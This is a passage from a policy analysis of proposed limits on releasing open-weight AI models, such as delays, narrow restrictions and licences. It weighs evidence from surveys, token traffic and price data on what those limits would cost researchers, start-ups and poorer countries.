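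Researchers also risked losing their accounts, because a safety test can look like an attempt at misuse and few companies had a proper appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen found that promises not to take legal action against researchers might be too weak to reassure them.

The review is two years old and mostly concerns hosted models that were already on the market. There is even less evidence on unreleased weights. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review, and a less established researcher might find it harder to resist a request for changes.

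Such schemes harm replication most. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. After they complained, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher programme. That helped, but checking those papers now depended on the company's goodwill.

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent body decide which researchers are admitted. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators already vet researchers in a similar way for studies of large online platforms. For unreleased weights, such a body could publish its criteria, keep a fixed copy of each model for later checks, and let the developer remove dangerous technical details from a paper but not unwelcome conclusions. It would have to admit researchers before the waiting period began, since a two-month application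 would use up most of a three-month wait.

Even a well-run scheme would suit established groups with a definite plan better than a student with an odd idea. The critics of *Deep Ignorance* could challenge its result without anyone's permission, including that of the team that produced it.

### What businesses use

In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, which represents American start-ups, wrote to the government to oppose a ban on Chinese models. Its letter cited a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and trains their founders. The Atlantic Council reports that nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models to power their products. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that nearly half ran most of their production on such models, but notes that nobody had independently verified it. A company that uses Qwen for one minor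 feature would fit the first description but not the second.

The survey also came from an interested party. Y Combinator signed the letter and is one of the association's founding members and largest funders, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The founders who replied may not be typical even of Y Combinator founders. If users of open weights were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, a true share of 24% would appear as 49%. Start-ups with little money and no old systems to replace are also more likely than a bank to try a cheap new model. The survey is reasonable evidence that many young software companies use open weights, but its results should not be generalised to American business as a whole.

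Broader surveys make the weaker claim plausible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of more than 950 developers, 79% of whom used open models. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) reports that just over half of the organisations using open models had put them into production; Mozilla gives the figure as 51%, compared with 63% for closed models. If that 51% applies to the 79%, about 40% of all those surveyed had an open model in production. Mozilla campaigns for openness but has published figures unfavourable to open models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% open ones.

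Traffic records don't depend on who answers a survey. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) uses figures from Vercel, whose gateway connects software to many models. Open-weight models handled about 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. Yet only about one in eight of Vercel's large business customers had an open-weight model in production in June, so the heavy use came from a minority. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the share of tokens had reached 56% by August.

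#### Price and competition

Kitson also reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2%. A shift towards cheaper models could lower the average without any seller cutting its prices. If a closed token cost ten times as much as an open one, a rise in the open share from 40% to 56% would alone lower the average by 22.5%. Customers would still save money, as long as the cheaper models met their needs.

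Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Cheaper hardware explains little of this fifty-fold drop. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, which would cut the price to roughly a third over three years. Better software, smaller models and competition must account for the rest. Business Standard reports that Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open models, because Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced other companies to cut prices in 2024. This is likely, but nobody has shown what prices would have been without open models.

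In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that a ban on open models would protect a few American companies from competition. He is answering Dean Ball of OpenAI, who believes that free models discourage investment in better ones. If Ball is right, a limit could encourage some innovation as well as prevent it. Stout replies that companies built profitable products on top of Linux, a free operating system. Neither offers much data, and both effects could occur at once.

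Much of this evidence concerns bans, which would harm businesses more than a condition on publication would. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports a prediction by Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under a ban on Chinese models. A waiting period for new models would let companies keep using the models they had already downloaded. During the wait, they could also buy access to the new model from its developer, as they could with Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they could not keep their data in-house when using it, retrain it freely or choose between competing hosts.

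### Whether most work stays below the frontier

Supporters of limits can reply that they want to restrict only the most capable models, and that most research and products use weaker ones. Dunivin counted families of models rather than sizes, so the study cannot show whether most use involves weaker models. Qwen, for example, comes in versions that run on a laptop and versions that need a data centre.

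The figures for Kimi give some indirect evidence that scientists who need one model as a tool seem to value convenience more than power. Of the 16,125 papers that used a single model family in early 2026, only 19 used Kimi, which consists mainly of very large models, compared with 3,544 that used Qwen. Kimi's share may have risen since, because the papers predate Kimi K3 and research takes time to publish.

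The reply is weaker for research that compares models. DeepSeek's models appeared in 26% of the papers that used several model families, and Kimi's in nearly 5%. Researchers cannot find out how dangerous the best open models are by testing an old one. Some findings do appear in small models, such as the effect of training on harmful data, which Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. But small models could not show whether the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would work on a leading one. A limit on the few strongest models would therefore affect a small share of papers, including some that regulators most need.

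Business use also mostly supports the reply. By June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is cheaper than the company's V4-Pro. Business Standard notes that open models led in tokens but not in requests. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models are good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Closed models lead on tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models reach that level about four months later.

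Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, is an exception. According to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, Cursor launched it on 19 March 2026 as "coding intelligence at frontier level". Moonshot had published the Kimi weights in late January. A three-month wait would have lasted until late April, so Cursor would have had to delay its main product, use an older model or get the weights under a private agreement. Heavybit invests in software companies and wants to show the value of open models, but Cursor confirmed the facts.

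Weaker models also depend on stronger ones. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, and published them alongside R1 in January 2025. If a rule had kept R1 private, DeepSeek could still have made and released the small versions, but outsiders could not have used R1's weights to make their own. A regulator that wants to limit this loss should assess each small version separately instead of restricting every model derived from a restricted one.

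### Delays, narrow limits and licences

| Limit | What researchers lose | What businesses lose |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of two or three months for models with new dangerous abilities | Early work on internals and safeguards, unless they get supervised access | Private hosting and free fine-tuning of that model until the wait ends |
| A lasting restriction on the few most capable models | Independent study of the strongest models, and exact replication of work on them | The best base for products such as Composer 2 |
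| An open-ended licence requirement for every release | All of this, plus the freedom to publish altered models with a paper | A predictable supply of new models, and possibly some of the small developers |

#### A wait of a few months

Delaying an occasional model does little harm, but if every leading open model had to wait, users would always be working with older ones. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can handle, so at any time closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. At the same rate of progress, a further three months would raise that ratio to about 2.5. An American rule would not have this effect as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their models without waiting.

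#### A restriction on the strongest models

The cost of a narrow restriction depends more on which models it covers than on how many. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads. A rule covering a dozen of these could disrupt far more work than one covering a thousand obscure models. The cost also depends on which country makes the rule. Dunivin found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single family, so an American limit on American releases would leave most of that research unaffected.

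If the restriction had no end date, researchers would remain unable to study a model even after it had stopped posing an unusual danger.

#### A licence for every release

A licence requirement creates uncertainty even when the regulator eventually grants the licence. A start-up can plan around a fixed three-month wait, but if the decision may take anywhere from one to twelve months, the start-up will probably choose a closed model that it can use today. A university team's grant could also run out, or a student could graduate, before the team gets permission to publish the models behind its paper.

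Small developers would find testing expensive because much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the model. Nobody has published reliable figures for these costs, but the small biology model described earlier can serve as an example. Training it takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations. If a rented processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training takes 12,500 processor-hours and costs $25,000. The question set and documents for *Deep Ignorance* cost more than $200,000, which is more than eight times as much. For a company that spends $100 million on training, the same expense would add about 0.2% to that cost.

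A public institute could prepare one question set for everyone and test small models free of charge, which would remove much of the burden on small developers. Most start-ups adapt existing models instead of training new ones, so they would avoid most of the cost if the licence covered only original models and major modifications. But such a licence, like the EU's threshold for modified models, would not cover people who only remove a model's refusals.

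### Poorer countries

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limits would hurt countries that cannot train large models themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the processors that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such processors, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. For most countries, the alternative to downloading a model is sending their data to a foreign company.

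He also claims that restricting weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers that nobody monitors. His evidence is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These examples show that buyers will evade hardware controls and that office workers will use a convenient chatbot despite a ban, but neither measures what people in poorer countries do when they cannot download a particular model.

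The comparison is also flawed because a downloaded model is usually unsupervised too. Gomes recognises that the same weights can give a country independence and let somebody remove the safeguards. If a limit led a Kenyan hospital to replace a model on its own computers with a hosted service in China, the hospital would lose control of its data, but the operator could monitor the model's use more closely than before. The limit would reduce supervision only if the hospital had been using a monitored service, or if it turned to an altered copy from an unknown source.

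His argument about dependence is stronger. Users of a hosted service need a reliable connection and a supplier that will not withdraw the service. The suspension of Fable 5 cut off foreign users in one evening. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Hosted access to a better general model would not replace either project.

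A limit on the most capable models would not stop them either, because a phone cannot run anything close to the frontier. Gomes himself expects countries without advanced processors to download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. Requiring a licence for every release could do much more damage, because a developer in Nairobi or Recife might have to pay for tests and wait for a foreign regulator's decision before publishing on an American site.

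Gomes would rather keep weights widely available and build monitoring into the chips that run them. That would take years, and chips already in use would lack it. For a temporary limit, he also considers a more practical option, in which governments restrict the weights but subsidise access to monitored cloud services. He expects this to keep more users on services where somebody can audit what they do. It would help a ministry that needs a powerful model for a few months, but only if the host promised not to cut off users because of their nationality.
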